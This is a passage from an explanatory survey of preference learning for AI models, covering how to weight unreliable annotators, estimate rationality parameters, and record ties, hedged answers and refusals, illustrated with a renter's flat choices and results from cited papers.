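| Estimated preferences, no weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated preferences and weights | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Discarding pairs gave mixed results, and the full method was best on all three measures. But the weights added only about a point. More of the gain over ordinary DPO came from re-estimating which answer people preferred and from dropping more pairs as ties (29% instead of 12%).

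*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical argument for weighting. It considers a learner that gets answers from several imperfect sources. Suppose the gaps between each source's choice probabilities and the ideal ones add up to 20 over 10,000 rounds. In the paper's worst case, a learner that gives every answer equal weight loses reward on the order of 20 × √10,000, or 2,000. The paper's weighted method, with ten sources, would lose about 50. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they illustrate how the losses grow and are not estimates for a real system.

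Most training data has only one answer per pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore estimate reliability from disagreement with the model. They give each comparison a reliability ρ between 0 and 1, and replace σ(d) with

ρσ(d) + (1 − ρ)(1 − σ(d))

An ordinary choice has a ρ of 1, a random pick has a ρ of ½, and a ρ of 0 means that the annotator reported the opposite of the true preference. The mixture with ε = 0.75 is the same formula with ρ at 0.625. The method starts with an ordinary fit, lowers ρ for choices that strongly contradict it, and fits again. Choices that agree with the fit keep a ρ of 1. For those that contradict it most, ρ can fall to 0, and the learner then reverses them.

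In experiments with 10–30% of labels flipped, the trained model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew. The model even beat one trained with DPO on the original labels, perhaps because those labels also contained mistakes.

It is hard to tell from a single answer whether it is an error. Luo and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows the true rewards, and assumes flipped and correct answers are equally likely, has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)) of misjudging whether an answer was flipped, where d is the difference in reward between the two options. That probability is 10% when the difference is 2.20 and 40% when it is 0.41.

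This could be harmful for Ana. Ten of her 100 sure picks went to the farther flat, and without those ten the logistic model's estimate of θ would be infinite. If the site mistook five of them for errors and reversed them, the estimate would rise from 2.20 to 2.94. Luo and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true relative sizes of the values, but the proof doesn't cover the overall scale. It also assumes that reward differences become very large as the data grows.

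### A language model that sets β

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison by asking a language model whether a cognitive bias, a systematic error in people's thinking, explains the choice. This judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects such a bias. The learner then calculates

β = σ(k × (t − D))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The training loss for the comparison is −ln σ(βd). On their larger dataset, the team set t to 0.4 and k to 30. A D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95, and a D of 0.5 gives a β of 0.05, so in practice the formula comes close to discarding every choice above the threshold.

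One example is a famous puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge should give that answer a high D. Someone with statistical training who picks the right answer should get a low D and keep a high β, even though the puzzle is easy to get wrong.

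The team tested the method on two sets of questions designed to reveal biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. CogBias has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, from which the team removed stereotyping because it is a social bias. They reduced each question to two answers, one biased and one unbiased. They created the preference labels themselves rather than collecting them from people, and made the biased answer win three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, then counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

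| | BRU (21 test questions) | CogBias (2,900 test questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 41% | 42.4% |
| Fixed or random β | 9–10% | about 1.7% |
| β set by the judge | 49.2% | 67.6% |

No fixed β (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) helped, because a constant can't change which answer most labels favour. With the judge, the language model ended up better than before training, although most of the labels were wrong. This improvement could be due to chance on BRU but was clear on CogBias. It persisted when biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones by five to one, with 53.5% of the model's answers unbiased. Training on CogBias did not significantly reduce accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

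The method's success depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher D in 98% of pairs. On CogBias, a much smaller model did so in 82%, after the team used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which it was usually wrong and reversed its verdicts on those. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

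The team also tested the method's tolerance for noise by adding random errors to the judge's scores. By their measure, the new β values still helped more than they hurt when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. But they only recalculated the β values and didn't train new models, so the results for individual biases are better evidence. They also didn't compare the method with simply discarding the choices that the judge flagged, so the experiment shows that a good judge is useful, but not that adjusting β works better than discarding those choices.

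### Whose values does the learner infer?

If a language model decides which of Ana's choices to trust, its idea of a good choice becomes part of what the learner takes to be her values. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a chatbot shouldn't pass on mental shortcuts that its users may accept without question.

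This is a good reply for the Linda puzzle, where logic settles the answer, but it is weaker for preferences. Suppose Ana picks the flat in her familiar district 80 times out of 100 because her friends live there. The judge flags those picks as possibly showing an irrational attachment to what she already has, so it gives them a D of 0.5 and the other 20 a D of 0.3. With the CogBias settings, the 80 picks get a β of 0.05 and the other 20 get 0.95. With a constant β of 1, the learner would put the familiar district ahead by 1.39. With these values, it puts the district behind by about 2.25 and will recommend that Ana move away from her friends.

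The estimate changes sign because β depends on which flat Ana picked. This means the probabilities of her two possible picks don't add up to 1, as they would in an ordinary choice model, so the formula is a weighting rule that favours the answers the judge approves of. The site could avoid this by setting β from the question alone.

Horter and colleagues tried a version like that on BRU, and it produced unbiased answers only 9.4% of the time, no better than ordinary training. It couldn't have done much better, because all four labels for a question got the same β and three of them were wrong. The improvement in their experiment came from the judge's opinion about which answer was right. A developer who uses the method for questions of taste should be able to justify that opinion without relying on the judge's own verdict.

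### Learning β for each annotator

Another approach estimates a separate β for each annotator from the choices themselves. Shejole and colleagues use the logistic model with a β between −1 and 1, where a negative β means the annotator tends to pick the worse option. Their method alternates between estimating the rewards with the current β values and updating each β with the current rewards. After each round it rescales the rewards to a fixed average size, since choices alone can't determine their scale.

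Every annotator starts with a β of 0.8. Suppose an annotator has made ten comparisons, each between options whose current rewards differ by 1. If she picked the higher-reward option in seven of them, the first update changes her β to 0.59. If she picked it in five, her β becomes 0, and if she picked it in three, it becomes −0.59. An annotator who picked it in 70 out of 100 comparisons gets 0.81 rather than 0.59, because the method assumes that β is near 0 until it has enough answers to show otherwise.

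The team tested this on two datasets with known right answers. In the first, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of which of two people looked older. The method ordered 79.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary logistic model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left little noise to correct. In the second dataset, 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The advantage was much larger when the team added artificial annotators, bringing them to 44% of the total, who picked at random, always chose one side or deliberately answered wrongly.

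Learning a separate β for each person works less well when each person answers few questions. In simulations with few comparisons and no deliberately wrong annotators, the ordinary model did better because there was too little data to estimate the extra parameters. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in MultiPref, where the annotators with the lowest reliability scores were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs.

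One way to reduce this problem is to estimate how β depends on people's characteristics, so that the learner can use data from similar annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adapts this approach from economics and estimates that relationship together with the rewards.

Money can help fix the scale for each person. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) analyses choices between options that come with known payments, and assumes that everyone values an extra euro equally. Suppose a €100 rent reduction raises Ana's chance of picking a flat from 50% to 73%, but Ben's only from 50% to 62%. Under that assumption, Ben's β is half of Ana's. But if Ben is rich and hardly cares about €100, he may be choosing just as consistently as Ana.

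### Learning β for each type of feedback

People may also be more reliable when giving one kind of feedback than another. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to real data for each kind and recovered rewards more accurately than with a default value, even when systematic biases made people depart from the logistic model. How well people act can also change which kind of feedback is more informative. When they acted very badly, their comparisons were more informative than their demonstrations, even with the same β for both.

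*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of feedback by giving each its own probability formula. Comparisons and demonstrations follow the logistic model. For ratings, the learner estimates the reward thresholds at which a person moves from one score to the next. For emergency stops, the chance that a supervisor halts a robot rises with the total severity of its mistakes. The learner multiplies these probabilities, so a developer doesn't have to decide by hand whether one demonstration should count as much as 25 comparisons.

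The developer still has to set the noise in each formula or let the learner infer it. In tests with simulated feedback, combining all four kinds gave the best or nearly the best results in four of six environments.

### Starting without knowing who is reliable

These methods need good reward estimates to identify reliable annotators, but getting those estimates requires knowing who is reliable. The usual solution is to begin by trusting everyone equally. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI systems understand emotions, starts every annotator's reliability at 0.5 and estimates it separately for each aspect of emotion. Separate estimates would let Ana's site treat her as reliable about commuting and careless about quiet. According to the benchmark's documentation, its reliability scores are model estimates, not independent measurements of accuracy.

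*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that gives each expert a trust value, which works like β and can be negative. If the signs of all the rewards and trust values were reversed, the learner's predictions would be the same, so the data can't show which version is right.

The team resolves this by starting with equal trust in every expert and all rewards at 0. The first update leaves trust unchanged, because changes in trust are proportional to the reward differences, but it moves the rewards in the direction that most experts favour. Trust then rises for the experts who agree with that direction and falls, possibly below zero, for those who consistently disagree.

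In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who preferred the worse option, this procedure always found the right direction. When it started with large random rewards, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, because trust went to whichever experts happened to agree with those rewards. With one reliable expert and three who preferred the worse option, it always failed from an equal start. With ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time across all mixes in which reliable experts outnumbered misleading ones.

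The majority therefore determines the learned rewards, which is a serious limitation for preferences. Suppose nine renters like quiet streets and Ben likes lively ones, and all ten are equally consistent. A learner that assumes they share the same rewards will assign Ben a negative β and treat each lively street he picks as evidence that people prefer quiet ones.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) makes the opposite assumption. Her method keeps β at 1 for everyone and learns a separate set of reward weights for each person, so it would treat Ben's choices as a different taste. It would also treat a careless annotator's random picks as evidence of weak preferences. Asking each person some questions twice would help the site choose between these assumptions, because Ben would usually repeat his answer and a careless renter often wouldn't. Repeating questions would not distinguish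 Ben from someone who deliberately gave wrong answers, but few people looking for a flat have a reason to do that.

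## How should ties, hedged answers and refusals be recorded?

It's hard to know how much to trust Ana's choices, partly because the site only lets her pick one flat or the other. If she could answer freely, she might say that one flat is slightly better, that the two are about equal, or that she can't compare them. Developers often collect such answers but then record them all as plain wins for one option.

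Recording every answer as a win for one option throws away direct evidence about the size of a difference. Suppose Ana compares the same two flats ten times on a property site and calls flat A slightly better every time. If the site records ten wins for A, the logistic model has no finite estimate of the difference, even though she said ten times that it was small. If she calls the flats about equal and the site makes her pick one anyway, it records a random pick, or a biased one if she leans towards the familiar district when forced.

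### Half a win each, or no answer at all

The simplest way to record a tie is to count it as half a win for each flat. If d is the reward of the nearer flat minus that of the farther one, and σ is again the logistic function, the tie adds ½ ln σ(d) + ½ ln σ(−d) to the total the learner maximises. The derivative of this term with respect to d is ½ − σ(d).

Suppose the site estimates that living ten minutes nearer is worth 2 to Ana. It shows her two flats, one ten minutes nearer and the other with a balcony. It has no data yet on how she values balconies, so it starts that value at 0 and its estimate of d is 2.

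| Ana's answer | What the site records | Pull on d |
|---|---|---|
| The nearer flat is better | A win for the nearer flat | +0.12 |
| The farther flat is better | A win for the farther flat | −0.88 |
| They are about equal | Half a win each | −0.38 |
| I can't say | Nothing | 0 |

The half-and-half label pulls the two rewards together until their difference, d, is 0. If the site keeps its value for the commute fixed, it will conclude that a balcony is worth ten minutes of commuting to Ana, which is sensible if she answered "about equal". But if she can't say which she prefers because the listing doesn't show whether the balcony overlooks a motorway, she has revealed nothing about how much she values balconies, and the site should not change its estimate.

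Mixing up the two answers distorts the inferred values. Suppose she compares 100 pairs of flats that differ only by ten minutes, and can't say which she prefers in 25 of them because a listing lacks a map. She picks the nearer flat in 66 of the other 75. The site correctly infers a d of 2 if it omits the 25, but infers 1.3 if it records each of them as half a win.

In an early experiment in training AI systems on human comparisons, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*) treated ties differently from pairs that people couldn't compare. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. People could prefer one clip, call them equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The team labelled ties as half a preference for each clip and left out the incomparable pairs. They also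 assumed that 10% of the answers were random picks. In a footnote about simulated answers, they add that ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

### Giving ties their own probability

With half-and-half labels, the learner still uses a choice model in which ties never happen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older models that predict how often a person will declare one. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, α:

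P(nearer flat wins) = σ(d − α)

P(farther flat wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − the sum of the other two

In 1970, Davidson started from a different requirement, that the odds of one option winning over the other should depend only on their rewards. His model keeps the ratio of wins at exp(d), as in the ordinary logistic model, and adds ties:

P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(nearer flat wins) × P(farther flat wins))

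Here ν controls how readily the person declares ties. In both models, ties become rarer as the options differ more. Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched options tie half the time, which makes α about 1.1 and ν equal to 1. The table shows how Ana would answer 100 pairs with a true d of 2, and what the site would infer. The counts are rounded.

| | Ana follows Rao and Kupper | Ana follows Davidson |
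|---|---|---|
| Picks the nearer flat | 71 | 53 |
| Declares a tie | 25 | 39 |
| Picks the farther flat | 4 | 7 |
| Estimate of d with half-and-half labels | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Estimate of d without the ties | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Estimate of d with the matching tie model | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Neither omitting ties nor labelling them half-and-half is always right. If her choices follow Rao and Kupper's model, omitting ties exaggerates her preference, because ties replace a larger share of her picks of the farther flat than of the nearer one. If her choices follow Davidson's model, omitting ties is correct on average but discards 39 answers. In that case, half-and-half labels halve every difference, which leaves the ratios between her values intact.

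Under Rao and Kupper's model, half-and-half labels change the ratios between differences because they shrink small differences by a larger percentage than large ones. A difference of 0.2 shrinks by 25%, to 0.15, and a difference of 4 shrinks by 12%, to 3.5. Random picks instead shrink large differences by a larger percentage.

Forcing people to break their ties has the same average effect as a half-and-half label, provided they break them evenly. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove this for Rao and Kupper's model. If a learner fits the ordinary logistic model to forced answers, then

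inferred d = d − ln[(1 + c × exp(d)) / (c + exp(d))]

where c is the average of exp(α) and exp(−α). The loss is never more than ln c, or 0.51 when α is 1.1, but that is a large part of a weak preference. Weak preferences seem to be common in chatbot data. In one widely used dataset, a user asks for help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user likes and the other asks what kind of programme, and reward models score the two almost identically.

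Liu and colleagues also propose correcting for this loss while training on data without ties. Their correction relies on the same assumption that people break ties evenly, so it would not remove Ana's lean towards the familiar district. They had no dataset in which people had declared ties, so they used language models to label the ties for their experiments. On those labels, training with the tie model gave better results than training without it.

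Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers record near ties as wins. For each sentence in a translation task, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, with the higher score as the winner. When they trained language models with DPO, adding the tied pairs as wins made the translations worse than training on clear pairs alone. A similar experiment with summaries had the same result.

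When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used either tie model, performance did not decline in this way. This is a weaker result than outperforming a method that discards ties, but including the ties also kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. *TODO* (2024) reports a clearer advantage, with another tie-aware version of DPO consistently outperforming the ordinary one.

People who rank chatbots face the same choice, because voters comparing two chatbots often declare a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier ranking that counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, and considers the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models as alternatives.

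### How people use a tie button

In most choice models, two options almost never have exactly the same perceived reward, so a person who says "equal" must mean "roughly equal". In 1956, Luce described a long row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker would be indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. Economists call this thick indifference because it covers a range of small differences.

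*The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) tested how people use a tie option when there is a right answer. The study showed 113 people pairs of lines and told them that one was always longer. The longer line was 240 pixels and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. People earned more for choosing a longer line, from nothing for 210 pixels to $10 for 240. In half of the 120 trials they had to pick a line, and in the other half they could also let the computer flip a coin. Each person saw each of the 12 pairs five times in each version, and the repetition was hard to notice.

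Ties were common, with 92 of the 113 people using the coin flip at least once. Together they used it in 12% of the trials that offered it. The share fell from 19% when the lines differed by one pixel to 2% when they differed by thirty. People took about 6% longer to choose the coin flip than to pick the wrong line, so it was not usually a way to finish sooner.

People also declared ties inconsistently. In 518 cases, a person declared at least one tie across the five showings of a pair, but they declared a tie all five times in only three of those cases. When people had to choose between lines one pixel apart, they were right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet only one person chose the coin flip every time for that pair.

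So Ana may call two flats about equal even though their rewards differ, or pick one without seeing a real difference. A tie model allows for this by giving every answer some probability. We can check Rao and Kupper's model against the experiment by setting α to match the share of ties at a difference of one pixel, and d to match the share of correct picks for every other pair. At nine pixels, the model predicts ties in 13% of trials, and people declared them in 14%. At twenty pixels it is less accurate, predicting 4% when the actual share was 6%.

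People also differed in how readily they declared ties. Those who were more risk-averse, or who thought the coin flip favoured other people, chose it more often. If Ana has an α of 1.1 and Ben never declares ties, half-and-half labels would make her preferences look weaker than his even if they had the same values. A separate threshold for each person would fix this, but the site would need enough answers from each person to estimate it.

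Judging lines differs from judging flats, because a person who can't see which line is longer still knows they want the longer one. Duffy and Smith point to a study of real preferences by Agranov and Ortoleva. It gave people lists of choices between a sure payment and a lottery, and let them ask for a random draw instead of choosing. Standard theory predicts that people will ask for the draw in at most one row of a list, but more than 70% asked for it in two or more.

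### Slightly better and much better

The threshold idea extends to any number of ordered answers. Suppose Ana can say that either flat is much better or slightly better, or that the two are about equal. The model adds logistic noise to d and sets four cut points, say at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. She calls the nearer flat much better if the noisy difference is above 2 and slightly better if it is between 0.5 and 2. Rao and Kupper's model is the version with only two cut points, at −α and α.

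| Ana's answer | True d of 0.5 | True d of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer flat much better | 18% | 50% |
| Nearer flat slightly better | 32% | 32% |
| About equal | 23% | 11% |
| Farther flat slightly better | 19% | 6% |
| Farther flat much better | 8% | 2% |

In this model, "slightly better" is most probable when d is 1.25, halfway between its two cut points. Ten such answers about the same two flats therefore give an estimate of 1.25 instead of infinity. If the site knows the cut points, a graded answer carries about 2.7 times as much information about d as a forced pick when d is 2, and 1.3 times as much when d is 0. Usually the site has to estimate the cut points, and they may differ between people, so Ana may say "slightly better" at the same d where Ben says "much better".

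Chatbot developers have more often used a margin. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators had to pick one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The training loss for the reward model was

−ln σ(Δ − m)

where Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, and m is a margin that grows with the stated strength of the preference. The developers tried small margins of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and large ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If Δ is 2, an ordinary win pulls it up by 0.12, and a win with a margin of 3 pulls it up by 0.73. The margin keeps the pull strong until Δ is well above m.

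The expression σ(Δ − m) is also the probability of a win in Rao and Kupper's model when the threshold is m. In that model, ties reduce the estimated differences. The margin loss has no term that does this, so an answer of "slightly better" can only push the rewards apart. The table uses the cut points above to compare the effect of one such answer on the reward difference under three treatments.

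| Treatment of "slightly better" | Pull when Δ is 0 | Pull when Δ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain win | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Margin of 1 | +0.73 | +0.12 |
| Ordered categories | +0.50 | −0.66 |

When the learner has overestimated a difference, the ordered model uses Ana's hedge to correct it, while the margin makes the error slightly worse.

The margin helped only a little. *Llama 2* reports how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on new pairs, grouped by how strongly the annotators said they preferred the response they chose.

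| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin improved agreement on clear preferences but slightly reduced it on the weakest ones. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the developers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

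Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Annotators still rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, but Meta trained only on pairs where the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better".

Discarding the hedged answers may have little effect on the relative sizes of the estimated values. With the cut points above, keeping only "much better" answers turns true differences of 0.5 and 2 into 0.88 and 3.3. Both grow by about 70%, so their ratio hardly changes. But the site would discard 74% of Ana's answers when the true difference is 0.5 and 48% when it is 2. The share discarded is likely to rise as chatbots improve. While Meta was collecting data for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that annotators called negligibly different or unsure rose sharply, because the models' answers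 had become more evenly good.

Lambert wrote in November 2026 that developers most commonly reduce stated strengths of preference to a chosen and a rejected answer, and that margins have not become standard.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Ana may find it hard to say whether a preference is slight or strong, but easier to compare two preferences. For example, she might say that she prefers a quiet street to a noisy one more strongly than she prefers the nearer flat to the farther one. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, turn such answers into margins. If the learner currently puts the weaker difference at 1.5, it uses 1.5 as the margin for the stronger one:

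−ln σ(stronger difference − weaker difference)

The learner holds the weaker difference fixed while it updates the stronger one. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The method also caps the margin, because training became unstable without a cap.

The team trained a small language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the answers. They used the scores to decide which of two randomly paired preferences was stronger. According to a separate reward model, the trained model's answers beat those from ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time. Training with margins taken directly from the scores did about as well, at 61.3%. When GPT-4.1 compared the preferences instead, using a sample of 5,000, the win rates were 62.2% and 56.9% respectively.

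The method did not make the model better at identifying which of two answers was marked as preferred in the dataset. With GPT-4.1's labels, the model was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for ordinary DPO. Another way of pairing the preferences raised this accuracy from 71% to 80%, but accuracy was just as high when the team replaced the labels with random ones, so the strength comparisons don't explain the gain. No people supplied labels in these experiments, and no one has yet shown that annotators find such comparisons easy. Chittepu and colleagues discarded the 7.9% of comparisons that GPT-4.1 labelled as ties.

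Ties are more central to *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), which presents a method for teaching a robot when a feature of its behaviour matters. A person sees two situations and says whether the robot respects a feature, such as a safe distance from the stove, better in one of them or equally well in both. If the stove is off, both distances are fine, and the person can call them equivalent. Recording that answer as a half-and-half label pulls the two situations' values together, so the robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Forcing the person to pick one would give the robot false evidence that distance does matter then.

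The learner gives these equivalence labels their own weight, which the developer can adjust. With simulated users, the whole method needed a tenth as many preference questions as competing methods to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% better after five to ten questions. In a user study, 12 participants were able to teach the robot their own preferences. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call the equivalence labels crucial, but these results don't separate the labels' contribution from that of the questions about individual features.

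### "Probably A, I suppose"

If Ana can type her answer, she may hedge in words. The site could translate "probably A, I suppose" into a probability q, say 70%, and use it as a soft label. The answer then adds q ln σ(d) + (1 − q) ln σ(−d), where d is now the reward of A minus the reward of B. A half-and-half label has q = 50%. On its own, a 70% label pulls d towards ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

This assumes that "probably" describes a small difference. But Ana may instead mean that A is much better, unless she has misread the listing. In that case the site should treat her answer as a plain win with a 30% chance of being reversed, as in the mixture models for unreliable answers. If the current estimate of d is 2, the soft label lowers it by 0.18, while treating the answer as a possibly reversed win raises it by 0.06.

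Research on soft labels offers little help with converting hedged answers into probabilities. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that trained reward models on preference probabilities instead of wins. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels helped a reward model learn from strong preferences without fitting them too quickly, and worked particularly well when combined with margins, but it calculated preference strength from reward models. Neither result shows what probability to assign when a person says "probably", and people use such words differently.

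The agreement figures from *Llama 2* are closer to what the site needs, because the annotators stated the strengths themselves. The final helpfulness model matched 80.7% of their "significantly better" picks but only 54.7% of their "negligibly better or unsure" ones. The second figure isn't a reliable soft label for an unsure pick, because it also reflects the reward model's mistakes. If the model were right about 60% of those pairs and the annotators about 75%, with independent errors, they would agree 55% of the time. The unsure category also combines people who saw almost no difference with people who couldn't judge, and the two should be treated differently.

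A site could calibrate Ana's hedges against her own behaviour. Some weeks later, it could show her a hundred pairs for which she had said "probably A" and ask her to choose again. If she picked A in 70 of them, a soft label of 70% would describe those hedges reasonably well on average, within the usual limits of repeated questions.

Omitting refusals can bias the estimate in the same way as discarding unsure choices. Ana may skip more of the pairs in which she would have picked the farther flat, perhaps because she feels she ought to want a short commute. The site would then overestimate how much a short commute matters to her. A single "skip" button makes such errors harder to detect, because people also press it when they like both flats equally or lack the information to choose.

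Changing the price can help separate a tie from an inability to compare. Suppose two flats are equally good for Ana, her α is 1.1, and €100 a month is worth 1 to her. If one flat's rent falls by €50, a tie is still her most likely answer, at 48%, because the difference is within her range of indifference. If it falls by €300, she should pick that flat 87% of the time. If she still says she can't compare them, she is probably missing some information or has no settled view, and a half-and-half label would record a preference she never expressed.

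## What goes wrong when the weights are wrong?

Every way of discounting Ana's doubtful choices relies on a number, such as a likelihood weight, a β or a share of random picks. The site has to estimate or guess that number, and often can't tell from her choices alone whether it is right.

Suppose the site asks about one topic at a time. Ana picks the nearer flat in 88% of the pairs that differ only by ten minutes of commuting, and the quieter flat in 73% of the pairs that differ only in noise. Because β and the reward difference enter the logistic formula only as a product, the site can estimate only that product, which is 2 for the commute and 1 for quiet, and at least two combinations of β and reward differences fit these values.

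| | Quiet matters little and Ana answers carefully | Quiet matters a lot and Ana answers carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| β for commuting questions | 1 | 1 |
| β for questions about quiet | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of ten minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Value of a quiet street | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted picks of the nearer flat | 88% | 88% |
| Predicted picks of the quieter flat | 73% | 73% |

The two settings lead to opposite recommendations, but more questions of the same kind would never tell them apart. Suppose a quiet flat is ten minutes farther from work than a noisy one. Ana is better off by 1 in the noisy flat under the first setting, and by 2 in the quiet flat under the second. To tell the settings apart, the site could ask her to choose between those two flats. She should usually pick the better one as long as her β for that question is positive.

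### What behaviour can't show

Even the assumption that β is positive doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour, however badly. They suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, they prove, some planner can make any reward function fit. If Ana always takes the nearer flat, these explanations all predict it:

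| What Ana values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A short commute | She picks what she values most |
| A long commute | She picks what she values least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |
| Doing exactly what she does | She takes whichever action pays off at once |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The second explanation differs from the first by only two minus signs. The last two need little more than a program that reproduces Ana's behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible. The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for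 wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

Which explanation the site uses matters for Ana, because the second would lead it to send her to the far end of the tram line. In physics, by contrast, the choice between two theories makes no practical difference if their predictions are identical, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out.

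No developer would build that site, but reaching the sensible answer requires beliefs that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But in one experiment they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

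Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he looks confident. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could see whether she was thinking about her cards or Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. The observer would also have to know what the parts of her reasoning represented, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

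Response times are a cruder measure of the same process. If Ana follows the drift-diffusion model, she would choose on very little evidence under the second setting in the first table, so she would answer the questions about quiet 16 times as fast as under the first setting.

### Guessing β too high or too low

A more direct way to measure β is to give people a reward function and watch how well they follow it. Ghosal and colleagues did this with a game in which players cross a grid of coloured squares, each colour worth a stated number of points. In simulations, a small amount of this calibration data was enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

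Ana's site could list an imaginary renter's values and ask her to choose flats for that renter. This would show how often she makes mistakes, but not how unsure she is about her own values, because she is told what the renter values.

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong β as regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random. In one simulation, the person was shortsighted and gave too much weight to the best moment of a route. Regret was 0.37 with the default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner was given the person's exact biases. Fitting β didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic, so it can't make up for every bias.

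They also tested seven people, who gave both demonstrations and comparisons. The demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery and the game ran at six steps a second. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made no significant difference for the comparisons, nearly all of which people answered correctly.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. With a high β, the learner assumes mistakes are rare, so it treats a slip as strong evidence. Suppose the site is deciding whether ten minutes nearer to work is worth 2 or −2 to Ana, and she takes the farther flat once by accident. Her mistake multiplies the odds in favour of −2 by 1.6 if the site assumes a β of 0.25, by 7.4 at a β of 1, and by about 22,000 at a β of 5. But if she never makes a mistake, her true reward fits her choices as well as any other, even if β is set too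 low.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a lower β when unsure, but this advice depends on their setup. They gave all the possible reward functions the same overall size, so a wrong β couldn't rescale the values. Without that limit, a β that is too low for one topic makes that topic look more important to Ana than it is.

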